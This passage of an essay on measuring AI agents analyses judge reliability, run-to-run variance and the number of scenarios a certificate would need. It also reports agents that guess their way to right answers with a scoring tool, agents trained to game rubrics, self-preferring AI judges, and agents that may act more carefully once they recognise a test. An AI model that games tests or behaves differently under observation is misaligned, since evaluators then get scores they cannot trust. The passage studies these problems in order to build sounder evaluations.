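Most comparisons of commercial interest are between strong systems, whose marks differ very little. On the chosen questions, differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance in marks across all systems, but only 1.9% among ten frontier models. The share among frontier models was also below 5% on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, although it was 15.7% on Arena-Hard. A single judge would put two neighbouring systems from the top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and using three judges would barely reduce the error rate. However, these neighbours were only about 0.01 points apart on a five-point scale, so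 the mistake would harm few users.

### Reference answers and pairwise comparison

Changing how judges mark can raise the ceiling without adding any judges. MT-Bench has its own instructions for judges, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for questions on mathematics, reasoning and coding. When Anand used these instead of the general 0 to 5 scale, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed for 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. The systems, questions and eight judges stayed the same, but the instructions, scale and reference answers all changed at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reference answers. Many agent rubrics already contain something similar to a reference answer, such as a criterion that names the correct restaurant.

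Such improvements may not carry over to another judge. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of the variance in scores to the choice of judge, 1.2% to the prompt style, and 5.6% to particular combinations of the two.

Judges agree much more when they only have to choose the better of two answers. Anand had four judges compare the answers of 12 systems with those of one fixed, older model. Incomplete data reduced the analysis to 11 systems, for which the ceiling was 0.99 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.00). Without the oldest models, it was still at least 0.95.

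Pairwise marking introduces a bias toward the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer was shown first than when it was shown second, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Both figures exceed the median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind, which was 7.0 points. Showing every pair in both orders balances the bias but doubles the marking.

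A win over another agent also doesn't show that either agent is competent. A certifier could compare each agent's work with reference work that experts consider just good enough to pass, but would then need such a reference for every scenario.

### Sharing the scenarios among several judges

A panel normally multiplies the amount of marking because every judge marks every answer. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) instead shuffle the scenarios and assign the judges in turn, so each of five judges marks a fifth of every model's answers. Each answer still gets only one mark, but each model's average reflects all five judges' preferences, which partly cancel out.

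In the invented example from the first section, one judge marking 100 scenarios gives a G of 0.75. Splitting the 100 scenarios equally among five judges would give 0.87, about the same as having three judges each mark all 100. Splitting them follows the OSCE practice of using a different examiner at each station.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on five models that also served as the judges. With five marks per question on MT-Bench, a single judge chosen at random disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of trials. Rotating the judges gave a different best model from the full panel's in 20% of trials. The top three models were within 0.14 points of one another on a ten-point scale, which means many of these disagreements were between models with nearly equal scores.

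The other test, MindEval, is closer to agent work. Each model conducts a ten-turn therapy session with a simulated patient in each of 50 scenarios. A single judge picked a different winner than the panel did in 20% of trials, and rotation reduced this to zero.

Zhu and colleagues report that differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in a single-judge MT-Bench score. That share includes differences in severity, which cancel out when one judge marks all the models. A rough estimate of the differences that don't cancel out, based on the published averages, implies a single-judge ceiling of about 0.57 for MT-Bench and 0.74 for the therapy sessions. Both figures are very uncertain because they come from only five models and five judges.

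Some of the disagreement looks like self-preference. Claude gave its own therapy sessions an average of 4.84 out of 5 and the next model's 3.39. No other judge put Claude more than 0.77 points ahead of the next model. But Anand found that self-preference explained less than 5% of the system-by-judge variance, so excluding judges from an agent's own developer may not improve reliability much.

A panel works best when its judges are really different from one another. Anand found that, among five models with downloadable weights, judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family. A copy of one judge, accessed through a second provider, disagreed very little with the original.

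### Severity and the pass mark

The ceilings above apply to ranking. When scores are compared with a pass mark, a judge's severity also counts as error, and it can be large. Sunkavalli's study used essays from websites where students practise for Brazil's national school-leaving examination, which is marked from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient AI judge gave 30 points more than the human markers and the strictest gave 189 points fewer, a range of 219 points.

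All 12 judges nevertheless had similar correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56. A correlation doesn't change when a judge lowers every mark by the same amount, so a tester who selected a judge by correlation alone would miss differences in how severe the judges are.

Trained people can differ much less in severity than AI judges do. On the English essays, the average scores of two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the strictest and most lenient AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with one pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but measured by standard deviation, the AI judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the two raters.

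We can estimate how much extra marks would help from Sunkavalli's variance components for the Brazilian essays. The variance is 14,552 for the essays themselves, 4,048 for judge severity, 3,716 for judges' reactions to particular essays and topics, and 1,877 for differences between repeated calls.

| Marking plan | Reliability for ranking essays | Reliability for a fixed pass mark |
|---|---|---|
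| One judge, one call | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One judge, three calls | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| One judge, unlimited calls | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Three judges, one call each | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Calling three different judges once each costs about the same as calling one judge three times, but is far more reliable. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) also supports adding different judges, because the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between repeated calls to one judge.

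Repeating the calls also did not remove the judges' average errors. On the English essays, Sunkavalli compared each AI judge's error, averaged over three calls, with the typical difference between two trained raters. The best AI judge had a smaller error than this difference on one of the four sets of essays and a larger error on the other three.

Severity isn't quite constant, although the table presents it that way. The AI judges were relatively harsher on the better essays in two of the English sets and on the weaker essays in another, with no clear pattern in the remaining set. Rewording the rubric barely changed which judges were strictest in Portuguese, but changed it considerably in English. A tester therefore can't measure a judge's severity on one test and use the result to correct marks on another.

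### When the judge changes version

Developers update and withdraw models, so a long-running test will eventually need a new judge. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same essays:

| Change of judge | Change in the average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
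| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. The largest was about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human marks, enough to make a school think its students had become much worse at writing. Sunkavalli used models hosted by one company, so changes in how that company ran them could have contributed to the shifts. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable before marking the English essays.

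Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would change while agreement stayed the same. This is fairly good news, because testers who monitor agreement would notice some changes, though they wouldn't learn whether the new judge was stricter or more lenient.

The table and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) both show that newer judges aren't consistently stricter. They aren't always more accurate either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive releases of the MiniMax models and found no robust gain in accuracy from one to the next.

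Switching to another developer's judge can have a similar effect. In *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests models on operational planning, two alternative judges gave higher scores than the regular judge by a roughly constant amount, and their rankings still correlated with the regular judge's at 0.92 and 0.94. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of phone agents, one judge gave runs an average score of 0.83, while people gave them 0.70. If the pass mark were 0.75, the judge's average would be a pass and the human average a fail.

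### Anchor sets

A tester can detect and partly correct these shifts with an anchor set, a fixed collection of performances that people have already marked. The judge marks the anchors at regular intervals and whenever its version changes. A rise in new agents' scores could come from a change in the agents or in the judge. But the anchors stay the same, so, as *Who Drifted* (2026) points out, a consistent shift in their marks must come from the judge.

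The simplest correction adds the average difference between the human and AI marks on the anchors to every new AI mark. Sunkavalli tried this with a pass mark of 600 and Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap judges, using 100 anchor essays:

| | False fails | False passes | All wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Average difference added | 10% | 16% | 26% |

The percentages are shares of all the essays. The correction more than halved the wrong results, but it also raised the marks of weak essays, so false passes rose from 1% to 16%. That may be a good trade when marking practice essays, but would be a poor one when judging an agent whose mistakes could hurt someone.

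A larger anchor set wouldn't fix this. Averaged over all the judges, the typical error was 191 points without correction, 167 with 10 anchors and 160 with 100. Most of the remaining error is disagreement about individual essays, which a correction for severity can't remove.

Monitoring takes few anchors if the shifts are large. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger version changes, but the 19-point change needed about 100. As a rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a shift,

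number of anchors = 8 × (standard deviation of the changes in individual marks / size of the shift)²

In Sunkavalli's data, the standard deviation of these changes ranged from 47 to 104 points. With a standard deviation of 60 points, a tester would need about 32 anchors to detect a 30-point shift.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* recommends testing a new judge on anchors before it marks anything important. If the marks have only moved up or down together, the tester can correct them. If the new judge also puts the anchors in a different order, the tester should re-mark the old performances. If the judge no longer distinguishes good work from bad, the tester shouldn't use it.

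Anchors for agents would have to include the files and the final state of the computer, since some judges inspect these as well as the agent's messages. They should also include runs close to the pass mark and come from several agents, because a judge may not be as severe toward a new agent with a different style as it was toward last year's agents, or may be more so.

### Correcting the human marks

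Anchors are only as accurate as the human marks on them. If a strict person marked most of agent A's runs and a lenient person marked most of agent B's, an accurate AI judge would seem to favour A.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, propose correcting human marks with the many-facet Rasch model, as medical examiners do. They reanalysed 15 people's marks for summaries of 639 news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several AI models and human writers. The version of the Rasch model they used adjusts for severity and for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

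T5 had the best raw marks of the AI models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human writers. One of those two models had received marks from an unusually strict rater who seldom used the ends of the scale.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Most raters marked all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a strict rater would have lowered every source's marks, and severity alone should have had little effect on the ranking. The researchers also fitted a separate model for each source, because a single model for all the sources didn't work. Scores from the separate models aren't strictly comparable unless the models share a zero point. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

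Correcting for severity requires overlapping raters, as it does in medical examinations. In a new check of an AI judge, giving each person an equal share of every agent's runs is simpler than correcting the marks afterwards. Correction would also make little difference to marks like those in HealthBench, where severity was a minor source of disagreement.

### From single texts to agent records

Anand and Sunkavalli both studied marks for single texts. The algebra of the ceiling applies equally to agents, as does the advice to add different judges instead of repeating one, but the numbers may not apply.

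Sunkavalli's data has only one essay per student, so it can't show how a judge's reaction to one student carries over to other tasks. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) used four texts from each of 30 students, marked by two people and seven AI models. The human marks were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI marks improved reliability. But the sample was small, and the models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old.

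Anand's judges gave an overall mark, while agent rubrics usually list criteria. To compare the two approaches, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four AI judges mark diabetes treatment plans written by AI models, with and without a list of points specific to the patient. The list widened the gap between better and worse plans by a factor of 1.8 to 5.1, depending on the question. It also changed which judges were strict. On five of the seven questions, Gemma-4 gave marks 11 to 15 points higher than Qwen-3.5 without the list, but mostly lower marks with it.

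This result favours lists of criteria, but it may overstate their advantage. The models had written the better plans with the help of reference documents, which probably covered many of the same points as the list. Anand found the opposite in a small pilot, where a checklist separated systems about a quarter as well as an overall mark did. The checklists probably differed in quality, since Baek and colleagues' list was specific to each patient and three diabetes specialists had checked it.

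Partial marks need a separate check. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. On the three most extreme questions, a more hateful comment didn't reliably get the next higher answer option, yet the models agreed well with one another on at least one of these questions. Judges could likewise agree closely on a criterion marked 0, 1 or 2 even if the middle mark means little.

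Several recent tests of agents have had more than one AI judge mark the same runs:

| Test | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *OmniaBench* | 5 | Unanimous on 86.3% of criteria; reliability of one judge's score for a run 0.78 |
| *Omni-Workspace* | 3 | Kappa of 0.87 to 0.91 on criteria; rankings of models correlate at 0.99 or more |
| *iPrefBench* | 2 | Kappa of 0.91 on criteria and 0.92 on whole tasks |
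| *Foundations of Proactive Agents* | 2 | Average scores for agents correlate at 0.95 to 0.99 |

Agreement on individual runs can still be poor. In *OmniaBench* (2026), the average difference between two judges was 6.2% of the available points, but for one run in twenty it was more than 26.6%, which could easily decide whether the run passes.

The correlations for rankings and averages are more encouraging. If two judges each mark enough scenarios, the correlation between their average scores for a set of agents is a rough estimate of the single-judge ceiling. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) had two judges mark 2,070 runs without knowing which agent produced them, and its results suggest a ceiling of at least 0.95. *Omni-Workspace* (2026) suggests a ceiling of about 0.99, although part of each score comes from automatic checks that don't depend on the judge.

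These estimates are probably too high. A correlation is unaffected by differences in how widely judges spread their marks, and it increases when the agents differ widely in ability. Two or three judges may also share preferences that a larger panel would reveal. Still, the figures are far enough above Anand's to suggest that detailed criteria and checkable results leave judges less room to favour particular agents.

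*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* also checked rankings against human verdicts, for 30 combinations of judge model and marking method. Success rates from the most accurate combination gave almost the same ranking as those from human verdicts, with a correlation of 0.97. But the ranking had 24 entries, one for each of four agents on each of six tests, so much of the correlation may come from some tests being harder than others.

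A study that settled the matter for agents would need:

- several agents of similar ability, some sharing a model but using different harnesses
- at least two runs of each agent on every scenario, to separate lasting strengths from luck
- judges from several developers, each marking every criterion on every run at least twice
- human marks on complete rubrics for a sample of runs
- published variance components, including severity and the agent-by-judge effect

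The closest study so far is probably *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026). Agents repeatedly analysed raw biological data in 24 scenarios, and four AI judges marked 792 of the runs using rubrics that covered the key decisions in each analysis. The judges' scores correlated at 0.93 on average. Part of this correlation presumably arises because some scenarios were harder than others, so it doesn't show how well the judges agreed about the agents.

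Unlike most such studies, this one also used a program to mark each final answer as right or wrong. Runs with the right answer averaged 72% on the rubrics, and runs with the wrong answer averaged 46%. If one run were picked at random from each group, the correct run would have the higher rubric score about 79% of the time. The rubrics therefore measured something relevant, but four judges in close agreement could still give a high score to a run that reached the wrong conclusion.

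Diks and colleagues don't report the agent-by-judge variance, although their data should allow a rough estimate of it. They do report that the four judges' scores for the same run had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 for scores from repeated runs by the same agent on the same scenario. The variance between repeated runs was therefore almost three times the variance between judges.

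## Repeated runs of agents, and how agents differ from human candidates

An agent can do well on a task in one run and badly in the next. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, and Doubao scored 0.10 all three times. A tester who stopped after the first run would have rated Gemini and Doubao equally bad. The repeats suggest that Gemini can sometimes do the task and Doubao probably can't.

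### Why a clinical examination can't separate luck from weakness

A medical student normally attempts each station once. If a strong student fails the chest X-ray station, they may be weak at reading X-rays or may have performed unusually badly that time. The first explanation belongs to V(cs), the candidate-by-scenario component, and the second to V(e), the residual. A single attempt measures only their sum. Repeating the station wouldn't help much, because the student would remember the patient and could look up the answer in between. Published estimates of case specificity therefore usually include some luck.

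A tester can rerun an agent from a fresh copy that has no memory of the first attempt. The spread between runs of one agent on one scenario then gives V(e), and subtracting it leaves V(cs). In a simulation in *Reliability*, the estimate of the interaction was much too high with one run per scenario and approached the true value as runs were added.

Copies of an agent also allow a check that medical schools can't make with human candidates. Anand collected two more sets of answers from each of twelve unchanged systems and treated the copies as separate systems. The true difference between copies of the same system is zero, so if a statistical test with a 5% error rate finds "significant" differences between them much more than 5% of the time, its margins of error are too narrow.

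### How far scores move between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words), running each combination ten times on every problem. Automated tests decided whether each solution worked, so none of the variation between runs came from a judge.

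A combination's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly, but the scores varied about as much as before. Small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can change a word, and two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points, so two single runs of the same agent would differ by at least 3 points about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

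Luck matters much more on individual tasks. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and only 15.5% in all five. Without luck, all three figures would be 34.4%. If every problem were equally hard for the agent, it would solve only 0.5% of them in all five runs.

When an AI judge does the marking, some of the variation between runs comes from the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its whole test three times for two models, and the standard deviations of their success rates were 1.21 and 0.70 points. Marking the same records three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. For the second model, re-marking alone appears to have caused more variation than new runs with new marking. This is implausible unless the agent's different settings explain it, so three repeats are probably too few to compare the two sources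 of variation.

### What the intraclass correlation measures

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, gave agents up to 64 runs at each question in two benchmarks. GAIA asks for short answers that take several steps and often tools to find. FRAMES asks questions that require facts from several documents. They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation:

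correlation = V(task) / [V(task) + V(run)]

V(task) measures how much the agent's success rate varies from task to task, and V(run) measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. The correlation between runs of the same task ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. It seems to be similar for Bjarnason and colleagues' agents. For DeepSWE-preview, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a correlation of about 0.5.

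The table shows some of the results, with V(run) calculated from the other published figures. Both models could search the web.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | V(task) | V(run) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easiest level | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.56 |
| GAIA, easiest level | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.77 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
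| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.74 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.50 |

An agent can have a higher correlation and still be less consistent, although Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher correlation as a sign of consistency. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's correlation was twice GPT-4o's, yet its results varied more than twice as much between runs. GPT-4o's results varied little because it failed almost every question. GPT-5's correlation was higher because it did much better on some questions than on others.

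They also say that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. That rule would cast doubt on GPT-5's lead of almost 14 points on FRAMES. It would also penalise an agent that solved almost every task on every run, because its results would vary little between tasks.

The correlation also doesn't show how well a test distinguishes agents. In the notation of the first section, V(task) for one agent is V(s) + V(cs), the variance in scenario difficulty plus the variance from that agent's particular strengths and weaknesses. It doesn't include V(c), the variance between agents. If two agents each solve the same 30 of 50 tasks on every run, both have a correlation of 1, but the test can't distinguish them.

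Mustahsan and colleagues found that the correlation fell as they added runs, and they recommend at least 32 runs for difficult tasks. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, it fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Most of this decline seems to come from how they estimate V(task). They use the variance of the tasks' average results, which also includes V(run)/T from chance differences between runs when each task has T runs. Subtracting that term gives a correlation of 0.28 with eight runs and 0.30 with 64, so far fewer than 32 runs are probably enough.

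### More tasks or more runs?

If an agent attempts n tasks T times each, the variance of its average score is

V(task)/n + V(run)/(n × T)

With a fixed budget of B runs, n × T equals B, so the second term is V(run)/B however the tester divides the runs. Only the first term changes, and it shrinks as n grows. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that it is best to use as many tasks as possible, with few runs of each. The same argument supports using one examiner at each of many stations.

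The next table applies the formula to 400 runs by an agent with a 73% success rate and a correlation of 0.66. The total variance is 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197, of which V(task) is 0.130 and V(run) is 0.067.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 11.5 points |
| 50 | 8 | 5.3 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.8 points |
| 200 | 2 | 2.9 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.2 points |

A common mistake is to treat every run as independent evidence. With 50 tasks and 64 runs of each, the same agent would complete 3,200 runs. The usual formula for a percentage gives a standard error of √(0.197/3,200), or 0.8 points. Allowing for variation between tasks gives √(0.130/50 + 0.067/3,200), or 5.1 points. The 3,200 runs contain about as much information as one run on each of 75 different tasks.

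Mustahsan and colleagues print the mistaken formula in their recommendations, although the confidence intervals in their tables account for variation between tasks. A reader who followed the formula would report an interval less than a sixth as wide as it should be.

The larger error applies when the 50 tasks represent a wider kind of work, as they would for a certificate. If the tester cares only about those 50 tasks, the first term is zero and the standard error is 0.5 points. The usual formula is wrong in that case too, but it overstates the error.

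More runs are worthwhile when new tasks are expensive to write or the benchmark has no unused tasks left. A tester also needs at least two runs on some tasks to estimate V(run). When two agents attempt the same tasks, differences in task difficulty cancel out but V(cs) doesn't, so adding tasks is still better than adding runs.

### How far the rest of the system changes the result

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 combinations of five parts of an agent's set-up: the information it receives about the task, whether it reasons and keeps that reasoning, how firmly the prompt tells it to check its work, its time limit, and its model. Each combination ran five times on each of four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA folds, for a total of 8,640 runs. The agents could use specialist AI models from published research, and a program scored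 their answers.

Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between repeated runs of the same set-up accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores. If we take that at face value, a single run has a reliability of 0.46 for telling set-ups apart, and an average of five runs has about 0.81. The 54% excludes runs that never submitted an answer, which made up 38% of runs on the RNA task, so users would probably see even more variation.

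Information had the largest effect. Average scores with the least and most helpful information differed by 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation between runs, depending on the task. The choice among three sizes of Qwen model made a difference of 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, and the instruction to check made almost no difference. For Claude Sonnet 5, however, the time limit mattered most. The wording of a scenario is therefore part of the test conditions for a certificate, like the written instruction at an OSCE station.

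A scoring tool increased the agents' checking much more than instructions did. The firmest instruction raised the share of runs that checked an answer against reference data from 19% to only 22%. A tool that scored the agent's current answer against the correct one roughly tripled that share. Few real tasks come with such a tool, so this result is an upper limit on what a checking tool could do.

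Bjarnason and colleagues' data show how much a harness can matter. These are the average success rates on the same 500 problems at a temperature of zero:

| Model | nano-agent harness | R2E-Gym harness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 22.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.8% | 35.4% |

Devstral-2 lost 28 points when the harness changed, while Qwen3-32B gained almost six. A certificate for Devstral-2 would mean very little unless it named the harness.

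*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem across nine agent benchmarks. Rankings of whole agents, each a model in a particular harness, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. When models alone were ranked and harness effects counted as error, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised these lower figures by at most 0.10, because the model-by-harness effect limits reliability however many tasks are added, as using a single judge does.

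### Do agents have case specificity?

Hardy and colleagues also provide the most useful estimate of agent-by-task variance. They analysed 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 harnesses, on 1,117 tasks. Their statistical model uses log-odds of success instead of percentages because each result is a pass or a fail.

To compare their results with clinical examinations, we can treat each whole agent as a candidate and each benchmark as a separate examination. Squaring and adding the published standard deviations gives these approximate variances:

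| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between agents that hold across a benchmark's tasks | 2.4 |
| Agent-by-task effects that the model can separate | 1.8 |
| Luck and finer agent-by-task effects | 3.3 |

Results on two tasks would correlate at 2.4 / (2.4 + 1.8 + 3.3), or about 0.32. Correlations between clinical cases usually range from 0.1 to 0.3, so agents seem to resemble human candidates in this respect. The correlation between actual passes and fails would be lower than 0.32, because a pass or fail carries less information than the log-odds.

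Even if everything in the last row were luck, averaging many runs of each task would raise the correlation only to about 0.57. Agents would still have lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks, nearly as large as the general differences between agents.

Wiedmann and colleagues' astronomy quiz shows how a weakness can persist across runs. The largest model answered 97% of the questions correctly when asked directly, but the agents could also consult a specialist model that answered only 67% correctly. They consulted it in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%, so more runs would only have shown the same mistake again.

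The size of the agent-by-task effect is still uncertain. Most combinations of model, harness and task had only one run, so luck can't be separated from the finest interactions, as is also the case in a clinical examination. The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. The task-by-model share of the variance was 0.4% with one method, about 4% with three others and 24% with a fifth. Hardy and colleagues treat the fifth estimate as an upper limit because that method has no separate term for unexplained variation within the named effects. They advise concluding that the benchmark lacks the data to settle the question when methods disagree this much.

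Evidence from language models without tools suggests that at least part of the interaction is real. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) hid some of the answers of 100 models and tried to predict them. Allowing for interactions between models and questions reduced the prediction error by about 6% and improved the predictions in all ten trials. If these interactions were only chance, allowing for them would not have helped to predict the hidden answers.

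*NetConfArena* (2026), a test of computer-network configuration, suggests that certifying an agent for one narrow type of task may not reduce this effect much. For a typical agent, broad categories of task accounted for 5.7% of the variance in scores, while differences between individual tasks written from the same template accounted for 56.7%. This resembles the Canadian medical examinations, where most of the error came from differences between questions about the same patient. However, the 56.7% includes differences in difficulty, and perhaps luck, so it isn't a direct measure of case specificity.

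### Other differences from human candidates

Rerunning is the main advantage of testing agents. The other differences in the table make a credible test larger.

| How agents differ | Effect on the amount of testing |
|---|---|
| Testers can copy and rerun them | Less: repeats average out luck, though they can't replace scenarios |
| They may have seen the scenarios | More: the test needs new scenarios |
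| Developers can train them on the rubric | More: the test needs new criteria too |
| They may behave differently when they recognise a test | More: some scenarios need a disguised version |
| They change with each version | More: each version needs its own test |

**Leaked scenarios.** Medical students can pass on what they remember of a station, but an agent's training data may contain a published scenario word for word, along with its rubric. *Reliability* points out that if one agent has memorised a scenario, its unusually good result looks like an agent-by-task effect. If all the agents have memorised it, the scenario looks easy. Either way, repeated runs make the result look more trustworthy, because the agent passes every time.

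Suppose an agent can pass 60% of new scenarios but has memorised a fifth of a public set. It will pass about 68% of that set, and adding more scenarios won't lower that figure if the agent has memorised the same share of them. Comparing its pass rates on public and new scenarios could reveal the problem, but with 100 of each, the expected gap of 8 points would have a standard error of almost 7. The tester would need about 560 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The two sets would also have to be equally hard, which the tester could check with agents that had seen neither.

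**Training to the rubric.** Students also learn what examiners look for, but a developer can have an agent practise against a rubric thousands of times. In the dinner task from the first section, most attempts failed only because they didn't name the right records. An agent that learned to list its sources thoroughly could raise its pass rate from 28.6% to as much as 91% without choosing restaurants any better. Testing it on new scenarios wouldn't reveal this if their rubrics also rewarded listing sources. The tester would need to vary the criteria or check the outcome separately.

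Some agents try to get a high mark for its own sake, even without such training. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents the scoring tool, the agents used it to search for the right answer by trial and error in 4.4% of runs.

Medical candidates know they are being examined, so an OSCE measures what they do under observation. An agent may also recognise a test, for example from an invented company name or an unnaturally tidy set of files. If it is more careful in tests than at work, its score will be too high, however many scenarios the test has.

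Testers can look for this by giving copies of the agent a plain and a disguised version of each scenario. With 100 scenarios, one run of each version and the variances from the earlier example, the difference between versions would have a standard error of 3.7 points, assuming the disguise had the same effect in every scenario. Five runs of each version would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points. Repeats help more here because the difficulty of each scenario cancels out when the two versions are compared. Finding no difference would be reassuring only if the disguise worked.

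**New versions.** A doctor's skill usually changes slowly, so a licence can reasonably last for years. But a developer can replace an agent's model overnight, and a new version of an AI judge can also change its marks. Devstral-2's results show that changing only the harness can make an old score useless. Testing the old and new versions on the same scenarios makes a change easier to detect, again because difficulty cancels out. But scenarios can leak each time they are reused, so the tester has to keep replacing some of them.

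## How many scenarios, runs and raters a certificate would need

A certificate's reliability depends on the error in one agent's score near the cut score. The generalizability coefficient also depends on the other agents tested, so it can be high even when that error is large. *Reliability* points out that a benchmark can have a high overall coefficient and still fail to separate the strongest models, because a scenario that a model almost always passes provides very little information about its ability.

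Harder scenarios would separate strong agents better, but an 80% pass rate indicates how well an agent does the work only if the tasks are typical of that work. A certifier therefore needs a written plan (a blueprint) that fixes how many scenarios come from each kind of work, and should draw the scenarios for each kind at random.

### Showing that an agent passes more than 80% of tasks

The certifier first has to choose two risks. One is the chance that an agent whose true pass rate is exactly at the cut score gets a certificate by luck, set here at 5%. The other is the chance that a clearly good agent is refused one, set here at 10%, which gives the test 90% power. Margolis and colleagues say the tolerance for each kind of error should depend on the harm it could do, so these figures are a policy choice.

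If c is the cut score and t is the true pass rate of the good agent, the number of scenarios is approximately

n = [ (1.645 × √(c(1 − c)) + 1.282 × √(t(1 − t))) / (t − c) ]²

The constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to risks of 5% and 10%. For a cut score of 80% and an agent that truly passes 90%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.4 + 1.282 × 0.3, or 1.04. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 109 scenarios. For an agent that truly passes 85%, the same calculation gives 498.

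An agent must pass 95 of the 109 scenarios (87%) to get the certificate. Because scenarios come in whole numbers, the exact risks are 3.5% for a false pass and 13% for a false fail. An agent with a true rate of 85% deserves to pass but would do so less than a third of the time. With 109 scenarios, therefore, only agents with a true rate of about 90% or better can reliably get the certificate.

The formula assumes independent scenarios and one run of each. If the 109 scenarios came in groups of five variants on the same template, and results within a group correlated at 0.2, the certifier would need 1.8 times as many, or 196. Running each scenario three times, with the intraclass correlation of 0.66 from the earlier example, would reduce the number of scenarios only from 109 to 85 and raise the number of runs from 109 to 255.

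Allowing resubmission requires moderately more scenarios per attempt if the certifier plans for it. To allow two attempts and keep the total risk of a false pass at 5%, the certifier can accept a risk of about 2.5% on each. Each attempt then needs a fresh set of 137 scenarios, up from 109.

### Showing that a dangerous mistake is rare

An average can hide a single disastrous action, so some criteria should fail the candidate outright. If an agent makes a critical mistake in a share f of scenarios, the chance of seeing none in n scenarios is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

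n = log(0.05) / log(1 − f)

To show that the rate is below 1%, the agent needs 299 scenarios without a critical failure. For 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

Many safe agents would fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would pass all 299 scenarios only 22% of the time, and an agent at 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 scenarios gives the same protection against a false pass, and the agent at 0.1% would pass 92% of the time. But a certifier may struggle to defend certifying an agent that did something dangerous during its examination.

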